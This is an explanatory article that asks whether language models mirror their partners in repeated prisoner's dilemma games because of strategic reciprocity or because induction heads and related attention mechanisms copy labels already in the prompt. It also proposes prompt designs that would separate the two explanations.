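# Induction heads and in-context copying as an explanation of mirroring in repeated games

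## Mirroring in repeated games and why its cause is unclear

Mirroring, in a repeated game, means playing the move that the other player made in the previous round. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often play this way when researchers enter them in games of cooperation. Economists who see the pattern in people usually take it for reciprocity, that is, cooperation in return for cooperation. A language model allows another reading. It receives the earlier moves as text, and language models tend to repeat text that already stands in their input. A model may therefore repeat its partner's move because of what the move meant and paid, or because the word for it has just appeared. ("Partner" here means the other player, whether a person, a program or another model.)

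### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting, and the pair of choices fixes what each of them earns. A common version uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | player 3, partner 3 | player 0, partner 5 |
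| **Player defects** | player 5, partner 0 | player 1, partner 1 |

In any single round, defecting earns a player more than cooperating: 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. A player who cares only about points therefore defects in a one-round game, even though two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get only 1. Over many rounds, defecting against a cooperating partner gains 2 points once, but each round of mutual defection that follows earns the player 2 points less than mutual cooperation would. This is a reason to cooperate only if there are more rounds to come. If both players know which round is the last, defecting earns more in that round, so it also earns more in the one before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

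The best-known rule for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, describe it as nice because it opens with cooperation, retaliatory because it punishes a defection at once, and forgiving because it cooperates again as soon as the partner does. The rule does not mention payoffs. A person can have good reasons for following it, but following it doesn't require any, since a two-line program can do it.

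### How a language model plays

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes a next-token probability, which is how likely that token is to come next in the text. Software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model has to be given the game as text. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that many later studies have adapted. It states the payoffs in sentences, lists what both players chose and earned in each earlier round, and ends by asking the model to choose option J or F. The researchers took the token with the higher probability, J or F, as the model's move. They then added the round's result to the prompt and asked again.

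The game record is the part of the prompt that lists earlier moves, and the action labels are the words or letters that stand for those moves. In this set-up, the record is the model's only memory of the match, including its partner's play. It consists largely of the same labels the model must now choose between.

### A score for mirroring

The mirroring score puts a number on the pattern:

mirroring score = P(cooperate | partner cooperated last round) − P(cooperate | partner defected last round)

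Tit-for-tat has a mirroring score of 100 percentage points. Against a partner who moves at random, a player who ignores the partner scores about 0, and a player who always does the opposite of the partner's last move scores −100. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) defines a simpler measure, the share of rounds in which a model repeats the partner's last move. This share can be high even when the model isn't responding to its partner. For example, a model that cooperates in every round with a partner who cooperates nine times in ten would repeat the partner's last move in about 90% of rounds, but its mirroring score would be 0.

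Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, published both probabilities for 25 models from seven developers. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22.2% after its partner had defected. Its score is 14.3 − 22.2 = −7.9 points. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the same subtraction gives 92.8 − 4.5 = 88.3. Affonso sorts the models into four profiles:

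| Profile | Behaviour | Example | After cooperation | After defection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Usually returns cooperation, seldom forgives | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Grudge-holder | Returns cooperation, almost never forgives | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| Unconditional defector | Rarely cooperates at all | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
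| Anti-reciprocator | Cooperates more after defection | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

The boundaries between these profiles are loose. A supplement to the study uses six classes instead of four and sets the upper limit for a grudge-holder at 3% cooperation after a defection. GPT-4.1 cooperates only 1.5% of the time after a defection, yet it appears among the strict reciprocators.

The scores also pool ten games, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In one of the others, players decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than 60% of them go. The sensible response to a full bar is to stay at home, so a low or negative score does not necessarily mean that a model is confused. Claude Opus 4.6 also played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, whereas Llama 3.3 70B played against other language models as well. The 96-point gap between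 the two models is therefore not a clean measure of how differently they treat the same partner.

### What models do with a partner's moves

Llama looks quite different in a narrower experiment. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used only the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in the table above and the neutral labels L (cooperate) and R (defect). They described a single previous round, asked for a one-character answer, and put each of the four possible outcomes to each model 50 times. Llama 3.3 70B chose L as follows:

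| Previous round | Llama chose L |
|---|---|
| Both played L | 50 of 50 |
| Llama played R, partner L | 49 of 50 |
| Llama played L, partner R | 13 of 50 |
| Both played R | 28 of 50 |

Cooperation is therefore 99% after the partner cooperates and 41% after the partner defects, which gives a mirroring score of 58 points, compared with −7.9 in Affonso's data. A mirroring score describes a model with a particular prompt. The two studies differ in the games, the length of the record, the labels, the form of the answer and the sampling settings, and nobody has varied these one at a time to find which one changes the sign of the score.

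The same experiment shows a weakness of the score, which can be identical for nearly opposite strategies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated after every outcome except the one in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation. Sonnet 4 therefore readily returned to cooperation after a defection and GPT-4o never did, yet both models score exactly 50 when the four outcomes are weighted equally.

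The score doesn't account for the model's own previous move, so in a real match it can show mirroring where there is none. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and the model tends to repeat itself. The partner's last move is then a copy of the model's move from the round before, so it often matches the model's next move, and the model gets a positive score without using the partner's move at all. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separated the two influences in ten-round games that five models played against copies of themselves. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the partner's last move shifted cooperation by 24 points and the model's own last move shifted it by 29. For Grok 4.20, the figures were 19 and 69. For Qwen3 235B, they were −9.5 and 75, meaning that it leaned slightly against its partner's last move.

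Copying could produce some of this self-repetition, since the model's own past labels are also in the record. But each model's prompt also described it as either cooperative or selfish, and Qwen3's cooperation rate was at least 68 points higher when the prompt called it selfish. An instruction that largely fixes the move for a whole game will make a model repeat itself whatever the record contains. Han and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause.

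Some models hardly respond to their partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares play with one fixed partner and play with shuffled partners. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled ones, which fits the idea that reciprocity depends on having future rounds with the same partner. The Qwen model in that study cooperated in every round of both conditions. The Phi model showed the opposite pattern from people, cooperating in 28.0% of decisions with a fixed partner and 50.0% with shuffled ones.

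Results on models from before 2025 are dated, but they shaped the current questions. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, released in 2023, play ten rounds against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again, so it punished without mirroring. It did resume cooperating when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against partners that cooperated at random at a set rate. These partners could not react to the model, which removes the tit-for-tat problem described above. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave readily as long as the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the partner always cooperated.

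### Two explanations for the same moves

Game theorists would explain mirroring as conditional cooperation. On this account, the model works out from the record what the partner did, relates it to the payoffs, and cooperates because the partner cooperates. The choice of label doesn't matter. If R meant cooperation, the model would answer a partner's R with R for the same reason that it now answers L with L. On the copying account, a label in the prompt, or a pattern containing it, makes that label more likely to come next, whatever the partner's move means or the payoffs are. The same would happen in a shopping list.

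A short match shows how far the two can agree:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Model | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

A conditional cooperator defects in round 4 because its partner has just scored 5 points while it scored none, and it cooperates again in round 6 because its partner has done so. A copier that leans towards Cooperate when the record is empty, and otherwise favours the partner's latest label, produces the same six moves.

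Probabilities may not separate the two explanations either. Suppose a model with no record of earlier rounds would choose L, the label for cooperating, 89% of the time (odds of about 8 to 1), and that seeing the partner's last label multiplies the odds of choosing that label by 12. The model then cooperates 99% of the time after an L and about 40% after an R. Llama's rates in the experiment of Pal and colleagues were 99% and 41%. This match isn't evidence for copying, since two adjustable numbers can fit any two rates, but it does mean that a mirroring score of 58 doesn't count against copying.

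Several other details of the behaviour are evidence against copying as the full explanation. Llama chose L more often after both players had picked R (28 of 50) than after only the partner had (13 of 50), although the record contains more Rs when both picked it. In ten-round games with an announced end, GPT-5 defected only in the final round, after nine rounds of mutual cooperation. A mechanism that only repeats the record would have cooperated again. Affonso reports a similar drop in Gemini 3 Pro, from 54.1% cooperation in round 9 to 0.0% in round 10.

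The other four models in the ten-round games cooperated through the last round, where defecting would have earned more whatever the partner did. Either copying a long run of cooperative moves or a firm habit of being nice would produce this behavior.

A model's written reasoning seems to show more directly why it chooses a move. Payne and Alloui-Cros had models explain themselves before each move and collected almost 32,000 explanations, many of which discuss the partner's likely strategy and the chance that the match will soon end. They conclude that this reasoning drives the decisions, and it may well do so. But the explanation becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its move, so the model can copy a label from it, and many experiments ask for only a letter with no explanation. Better-designed prompts can help distinguish strategic reasoning from copying, as can examining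 how the model computes the label's probability.

### The parts of the model that carry a past move forward

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers, often several dozen. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes an update from the vector at each position and adds it to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. At first it encodes little more than the token's identity, but later layers add information about the context. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities, which in a game include the probabilities of the two action labels.

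Much of a layer's computation handles each position separately, but each layer also has many attention heads, which carry information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to every token up to that point, with the weights adding up to one, and copies information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights. An earlier token can affect a later position only through attention heads. Whether a model takes its partner's defection into account or merely repeats the label, information about the recorded move has to pass through some of these heads to reach the position where the model chooses. The leading candidates for producing plain repetition are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next.

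## How induction heads and other copying mechanisms work

An induction head completes patterns of the form A B ... A. When token A appears again, the head makes B, the token that followed it earlier, more likely to come next. For example, if a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". This works for any two tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in the training data, because the head finds the pair in the prompt and doesn't need to have stored it. The head needs help from another head in an earlier layer to do this.

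### Queries, keys and outputs

Every attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends, called the query-key circuit, and another that determines what information it takes from there, called the output-value circuit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the mathematics of both.

In the query-key part, the head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position, and a key from the residual stream at every position so far. Queries and keys are lists of numbers of the same length, d. The head multiplies the query and a key entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by √d. This gives the match m(i, j) between the current position i and position j. The attention weight on j is then

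a(i, j) = e^m(i, j) ÷ [e^m(i, 1) + e^m(i, 2) + … + e^m(i, i)]

The exponentials concentrate attention on good matches. If the match is 4 at one position and 0 at four others, the first position gets 54.6 ÷ 58.6, or 93%, of the attention.

In the output-value part, the head multiplies the vector at each position by learned weights, averages the results according to the attention weights, and adds this average to the residual stream at the current position. The model computes its next-token probabilities from a raw score for each token, called a logit, so a head can favour a token directly by adding a vector that increases its logit. An increase of 2.5 multiplies the token's odds against any other token by about 12. A copier would need an increase of roughly this size to reproduce the cooperation rates that Pal and colleagues measured in Llama 3.3 70B.

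### The induction circuit step by step

When the text enters the first layer, the vector at B contains information about B but none about the token before it. A single head at the second A could find the first A, since the two tokens are the same, but it couldn't pick out B as the token that came next. The circuit needs two heads in different layers, and one-layer transformers never form induction heads, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The two heads work as follows:

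1. At B, a previous-token head attends one position back and adds information about A to B's residual stream. The vector at B now records both that the token is B and that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query that encodes the current token, A.
3. The induction head computes its keys from the part of each vector that records the preceding token. The key at B therefore encodes A. It matches the query, and most of the attention goes to B.
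4. The output-value part reads the identity of the token at B and adds a vector that raises the logit of B.

The head finds a match without using B's identity, and its output depends only on B, so the same head works for any B. If A has not occurred before, the head typically attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position number. The induction head then shifts that number forward by one and attends to the token there.

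The step-by-step account is a simplification even for small models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' study, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes a test on two-layer transformers. His team replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to prediction remained. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token preserved 99% of its contribution. Making the induction head attend only to exact A B ... A matches, or to the first token when there was no match, preserved about 65%. Letting it match two preceding tokens as well as one preserved another 10%.

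### The induction score

To find induction heads in a model, researchers give it a block of random tokens twice in a row. Random tokens rule out heads that attend to a word merely because it would fit well in ordinary text. For each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the same one in the first copy. With a block of n different tokens, a simple induction score is the average of these attention weights:

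induction score = [a(n + 1, 2) + a(n + 2, 3) + … + a(2n, n + 1)] ÷ n

For the three-token block K M Q, the model reads K M Q K M Q. Suppose a head has these attention weights:

| Current position | Token to copy | Attention to that token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (K) | M at position 2 | 0.9 |
| 5 (M) | Q at position 3 | 0.8 |
| 6 (Q) | K at position 4 | 0.7 |

Its induction score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.21 on this sequence and only about 0.014 with a block of 50 tokens, so longer blocks make induction heads easier to distinguish from heads that attend evenly.

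The induction score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, and they score this separately. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head scored 0.75 for attention and 0.89 for copying. Another, which helped with translation between English, French and German, scored 0.85 for attention but only 0.20 for copying. A few heads in their larger models had high attention scores but negative copying scores, meaning they made the matched token less likely. A researcher who selects heads by induction score alone may therefore pick some that suppress repetition.

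### From two-layer models to large ones

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021, in two-layer, attention-only transformers. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues tested whether the same mechanism accounts for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They followed 34 transformers through training and compared their prediction error at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the advantage at the later position jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average.

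The researchers tested whether this was a coincidence by altering the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token. This change lets one-layer models form the pattern without a previous-token head, and they then showed the jump too. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The researchers didn't run such ablations on their largest models, and they describe their evidence for those models as mainly correlational.

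The change during training also introduced an error typical of copying. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so the models now predicted it again.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes induction heads as parts of broader circuits spread across many components. The basic principle of retrieving a token by matching what came before it still holds in larger models, but the computation is more complex. For example, induction heads don't all treat repeated text in the same way.

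### Choosing among several earlier matches

In a game record, the words before each label recur in every round, often with different labels after them. An induction head then has many earlier matches and no single token to copy. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. One induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and another about equally to all of them. If heads behave this way on a game record, these three would favour the most recent label, the opening label and the most common label, respectively.

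Two of the heads also responded to the quality of a match. When the researchers scrambled the third repetition so that it no longer helped to predict the rest, these heads almost stopped attending to it. The demonstration covered only one phrase and five heads in one layer of one model, but a larger study found the same kind of behaviour.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences in which the current token alone could not determine the next one. For example, if the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" repeat in random order, c is followed by a in the second chunk and by b in the third. A head that attends equally to every token that has followed c cannot predict which comes next. It has to use the tokens before c to identify the current chunk. In the main version of the task, eight random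 tokens were arranged in four different orders, and each order appeared eight times.

Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. Each had context-sensitive induction heads in its later layers, which learned to attend to the tokens that had followed the current token in the correct chunk. Induction heads in earlier layers did not learn to do this. The researchers found a similar difference in ordinary sentences. One prompt mentioned the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then mentioned the Alamo again and ended with "San". A context-sensitive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early induction head attended about equally to both.

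Saanum and colleagues tested whether the models depended on induction heads by setting the output of every induction head to zero. Accuracy on the random-token sequences fell to chance in the 0.5B and 1.5B models. In the 3B model it dropped severely but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had small or negligible effects, so the drop was not simply due to the number of heads removed.

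This is strong evidence that these models need induction heads to continue a repeated sequence, but weaker evidence about games. The sequences consisted of random tokens, so the models had little besides repetition to base predictions on, and the researchers had selected the heads for their response to repeated random tokens. A game prompt also contains payoffs and instructions that could influence the model's move.

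To find the source of the context information, Saanum and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, on the output of each attention head. From some heads, a probe could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the current chunk was the same as the one before. They call these context matching heads. One of them seemed to be an ordinary previous-token head. When they removed it from the 1.5B model, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost its preference for those in the right chunk. The likely explanation is that several heads, each moving information forward by one token, can together pass on a longer stretch of context.

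Context-sensitive copying can resemble a strategy. Suppose the model cooperated after a round of mutual defection earlier in a match. After another round of mutual defection, a context-sensitive head could match the two situations and make the cooperative label more likely. So a model whose move depends on what both players did in the last round could still be copying, if the record already contains a similar round and what followed it.

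### Other components that produce or prevent an echo

Induction heads are only one of the components that affect whether a label recurs:

| Component | What it matches | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | The current token, with the token before an earlier position | A higher logit for the token at that position |
| Name mover head | A name that fits the current place in the sentence | A higher logit for that name |
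| Function vector head | Examples of a task in the prompt | A vector that encodes the task |
| Repetition neuron | Signs at the current position that the text is repeating | A push towards more repetition |
| Copy suppression head | The token the model is about to predict, with an earlier occurrence of it | A lower logit for that token |

Name mover heads show that copying doesn't require a repeated phrase. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about John and Mary at a shop that stops just before the name of the person Mary gives milk to. GPT-2 Small uses three name mover heads to copy "John", although nothing like "milk to John" appeared earlier. If a similar head attended to the partner's latest move in a game prompt, it could produce mirroring without an induction head.

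Function vector heads carry a description of the task instead of a particular word. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the right continuation is "small", which the model can't copy because it isn't in the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues describe evidence that several attention heads together build a vector for the task shown by the examples. Adding that vector to the residual stream makes the model perform the task on a new prompt without examples. Researchers have since used ablation to compare how much these heads and induction heads contribute to in-context learning.

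Repetition neurons are in the part of a layer that processes each position separately. A neuron there becomes active when the current vector contains a certain pattern, and it then adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation. Repetition neurons become more active once the text has begun to repeat, and their output favours further repetition. They have no access to earlier positions, so they depend on attention heads for the information that something is repeating. They can strengthen copying that those heads have started, but they cannot find the partner's move by themselves.

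Some neurons instead suppress unlikely continuations, including an immediate repetition of the last token, according to Ferrando and colleagues. A neuron that is active during repetition may therefore be promoting or suppressing it, and we can tell which only from the neuron's output.

McDougall and colleagues describe in much more detail an attention head that suppresses copying, in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers. For the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components wrongly predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". An induction head's query encodes the current token, whereas this head's query depends on the token the model is about to predict.

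For about 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also removed everything the head does except attending to a predicted token and suppressing it, and this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when suppression begins or how strong it will be in a given text.

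In a game, both labels usually appear in the prompt, so the head can suppress either one. It suppresses a label that the model already favours, which should bring the two probabilities closer together. A model could therefore contain strong copying heads and still have a modest mirroring score.

Copy suppression can also make the drop in performance after an ablation understate how much the removed heads normally contribute. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three name mover heads from GPT-2 Small, later heads made up for part of the loss. Two copy suppression heads accounted for 39% of this compensation. The model now predicted the copied name less strongly, so these heads suppressed it less.

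### Copying a token and continuing a rule

The rule "play what the partner last played" requires a label that has just appeared in the record. A head that copies the partner's latest label and a function vector head that carries this rule will favour the same move. They disagree if the record shows the reverse rule, with the model playing whichever label its partner did not play in the round before:

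| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | J | F | F | J | |
| Model | J | F | J | J | ? |

The partner played J in round 4, so the reverse rule gives F in round 5. Copying either the partner's latest label or the model's own gives J.

A context-sensitive induction head could also produce F without anything that encodes the rule. Both players chose J in rounds 1 and 4, and the model played F in round 2, so the head can match round 4 to round 1 and copy the move that followed. In a game with two moves and a long enough record, most situations have an earlier match like this. If the labels then changed to X and Y, a head that matched exact tokens would have no earlier example to copy when the partner first played X, but the reverse rule would still give Y.

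Some induction heads retrieve answers from the prompt by matching meaning as well as exact tokens, so the boundary between copying and more abstract pattern matching is uncertain. Olsson and colleagues gave their 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. One head, which also copied random sequences, placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, even when the words were different.

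Copying a label or continuing a rule is not the same as conditional cooperation. A model can infer the rule "play what the partner last played" from the record of play without using the fact that J means cooperation or that mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points. A model that only follows this rule will keep mirroring its partner even when the payoffs change and mirroring no longer makes sense.

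## Writing a game prompt in which copying and conditional cooperation predict different moves

What a copying mechanism predicts depends on the exact wording of the prompt. A researcher can therefore choose a wording for which copying and conditional cooperation lead to different moves. Suppose a prompt gives the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, with C for cooperating and D for defecting, and then this record:

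```
Round 1: You played C. Partner chose C.
Round 2: You played C. Partner chose C.
Round 3: You played C. Partner chose D.
Round 4: You played
```

The next token is the model's move. An induction head can match "You played" with the same words in each of the three earlier rounds. C came next every time, so the head makes C more likely. Some induction heads attend most to the latest match and others to the first, but C follows both here. The partner's D comes after "Partner chose", which doesn't match "You played".

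| Mechanism | What it uses | Move in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | The labels after "You played": C, C, C | C |
| Copying the most frequent label | Five Cs and one D | C |
| Copying the last label in the text | The partner's D in round 3 | D |
| Tit-for-tat rule | The partner's last move | D |
| Conditional cooperation | The partner's defection, which left the model with 0 points | D |

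These predictions, like the others below, follow from the definitions of the mechanisms and aren't experimental results. In a real model, many components affect the two probabilities at once.

Given this record, simple induction makes the model repeat its own moves rather than its partner's. A player that used only induction would keep its opening move for the whole match, and its mirroring score would be 0. Induction is therefore one possible cause of the self-repetition that Han and colleagues measured.

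If the model answers D, neither the induction head nor the count of labels decided the move, which leaves the other three explanations. An answer of C is harder to interpret, because a player that forgives or always cooperates would also play C.

### How the layout changes the prediction

An induction head can favour the partner's move instead of the model's own, but only under certain layouts. Each row below presents the same three rounds of play:

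| Layout of round 3, and end of the prompt | Induction head | Last label in the text | Tit-for-tat or conditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You played C. Partner chose D." Ends with "You played" | C | D | D |
| "Partner chose D. You played C." Ends with "You played" | C | C | D |
| "You played C. Partner played D." Ends with "You played" | C or D | D | D |
| "Round 3: D, C", partner first. Ends with "Round 4:" | C or D | C | D |
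| Chat, with each of the model's moves in its own reply | C | D | D |

Putting the partner's move first is not enough to make an induction head mirror the partner, because the prompt in the second row still ends with the words that come before the model's own moves. However, the new order changes the last label in the text from D to C, so copying that label no longer gives the same answer as tit-for-tat.

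In the third row, the word "played" comes before both players' moves. A head that matches two words, "You played", still predicts C. A head that matches only "played" has six earlier matches, five of them followed by C. It predicts C if it attends to all six equally and D if it attends mostly to the latest.

The fourth row uses bare labels and puts the partner's first, so the colon after each round number comes just before the partner's move. Those colons are followed by C, C and D, so the head again predicts D only if it favours the latest match. Simple induction can therefore produce mirroring in these two layouts only through heads that favour recent text. Saanum and Schulz found such a head in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

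Chat formats have the opposite effect. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies. If a researcher runs the game as a conversation, the partner's moves appear in the user's messages, and each of the model's moves comes right after the marker that opens its reply. When the model has to move in round 4, the prompt ends with that marker. An induction head finds the three earlier markers, each followed by C.

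This changes if the researcher puts the whole record into one user message, as many studies do. The prompt then has only one marker for the model's turn, at the end, so the head has no earlier reply to copy. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) used a chat template when models played matches, but a plain string without chat markers when examining a model's internal activity. The token just before the answer therefore differed between the two setups, and a copying mechanism might have behaved differently too.

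### The partner's first defection

In round 4 of the worked record, the model responds to its partner's first defection. A context-sensitive induction head could copy what the model did after an earlier round with the same outcome, but no earlier round has that outcome. The record has two rounds of mutual cooperation, each followed by C, and no example of how the model responds to a D.

The partner's later defections are less informative than the first. If the model plays D in round 4, the record from then on contains a D played in response to a D. When the partner defects again, a context-sensitive head can copy that response, which produces the same move as tit-for-tat. A cooperation rate that pools every round after a defection therefore mixes rounds that can distinguish copying from conditional cooperation with rounds that may not.

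The partner's first defection best separates copying from conditional cooperation when the prompt lists the partner's move first in each round. Tit-for-tat and conditional cooperation then both produce D, while matching "You played", counting labels, copying the last label and matching the previous outcome do not. However, a head might still copy D by finding the partner's latest label through the word "Partner", much as GPT-2's name mover heads find a name that fits the sentence. Rewording can't easily prevent this, since the prompt has to show which moves were the partner's.

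A suitable comparison is a record that is identical except that the partner cooperates in round 3. The model's own moves are then the same in both records, so it can't give different answers just by repeating itself. *SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in language-model agents, defines a measure with the same contrast:

cooperation drop = P(cooperate | both cooperated) − P(cooperate | model cooperated, partner defected)

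In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 50 of 50 answers when its partner had cooperated and in 13 of 50 when its partner had defected, a drop of 74 percentage points. The prompts described only one previous round, so they contained no earlier response to a defection for the model to copy. A head that copied the model's own last move would have favoured cooperation in both cases, so it can't explain the drop, but a head that copied the partner's label could.

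The match in which Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a one-time defector is a longer version of this test. The defection came in round 1, and J stood for cooperating and F for defecting:

| Round | GPT-4's own last move | Partner's last move | GPT-4's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | J | F | F |
| 3 | F | J | F |
| 4 to 10 | F | J | F |

GPT-4's move matches its partner's last move in round 2 and its own last move in every later round. The two labels appear equally often among the recorded moves throughout, so their frequency doesn't predict GPT-4's next move. Its refusal to cooperate again is consistent with both a grudge strategy and copying its own last move, and only round 2 is evidence against that kind of copying.

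Akata and colleagues report that when the prompt mentioned mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3, although its own defection was still in the record. If GPT-4 tended to copy that defection, one sentence about mistakes was enough to outweigh the tendency.

### Changing the labels

A researcher can also remove the labels that a head might copy, by drawing new ones for every round and stating what each of them means:

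| Round | Label for cooperating | Label for defecting | Model | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J | F | J | J |
| 2 | Q | X | Q | Q |
| 3 | R | H | R | H |
| 4 | Y | W | ? | |

None of the labels from rounds 1 to 3 is a legal move in round 4, so copying an earlier move can't produce a valid answer. A conditional cooperator plays W. But the description of round 4 contains both Y and W, so the researcher has to vary which comes first. Akata and colleagues left several models out of their main experiments, including Falcon-40b and Llama 2 13B, because those models chose the first option listed more than 95% of the time.

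Affonso draws labels from six pairs of letters, including these four, and keeps the same two labels for a whole match. This averages out a preference for a particular letter over many matches, but a head can still copy the labels within a match. New labels may also affect play in other ways, since Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that models cooperated at different rates when neutral words replaced Cooperate and Defect.

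A model can continue a rule even when every round uses new labels. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with sequences of three random tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, and no two examples shared a token. Llama 3 70B completed the third correctly 95% of the time. A model with this ability could infer a mirroring rule from the record and apply it to Y and W.

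The first defection makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Rounds 1 to 3 fit tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation equally well, so a model that took its rule only from the record could play either Y or W. A model that had learned tit-for-tat from its training data could play W without an example.

### Changing the payoffs

To separate a rule from conditional cooperation, a researcher can choose payoffs that make the matching move a mistake. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, drew payoffs at random, and the example prompt they print happens to be such a case. The model's payoffs in it are:

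| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Model plays A** | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| **Model plays B** | 9.6 | 7.9 |

Both players chose A in the last recorded round, so the model would choose A again if it repeated its own move, repeated its partner's move or copied the last label in the record. But the payoffs favour B, because the model's lowest payoff from B is higher than its highest payoff from A.

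Unlike that example, the game of chicken involves cooperation, and it allows a similar test. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperating partner 1. A model that expects its partner to defect again can expect 1 point from cooperating and 0 from defecting, but tit-for-tat still defects. The prompt should state that the current round is the last, because otherwise the model might defect to pressure its partner into cooperating later, which can be sensible. Affonso's public data include two versions of chicken that the reciprocity figures leave out, so anyone could compute a mirroring score for them.

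| Design choice | What it rules out as the cause of a matching move | Could a rule still cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's move first in each round | Copying the last label in the record | Yes |
| Different words before the two players' moves | An induction head that matches the model's turn with the partner's moves | Yes |
| Partner's first defection | Copying an earlier answer to a defection | Yes, especially a rule from training |
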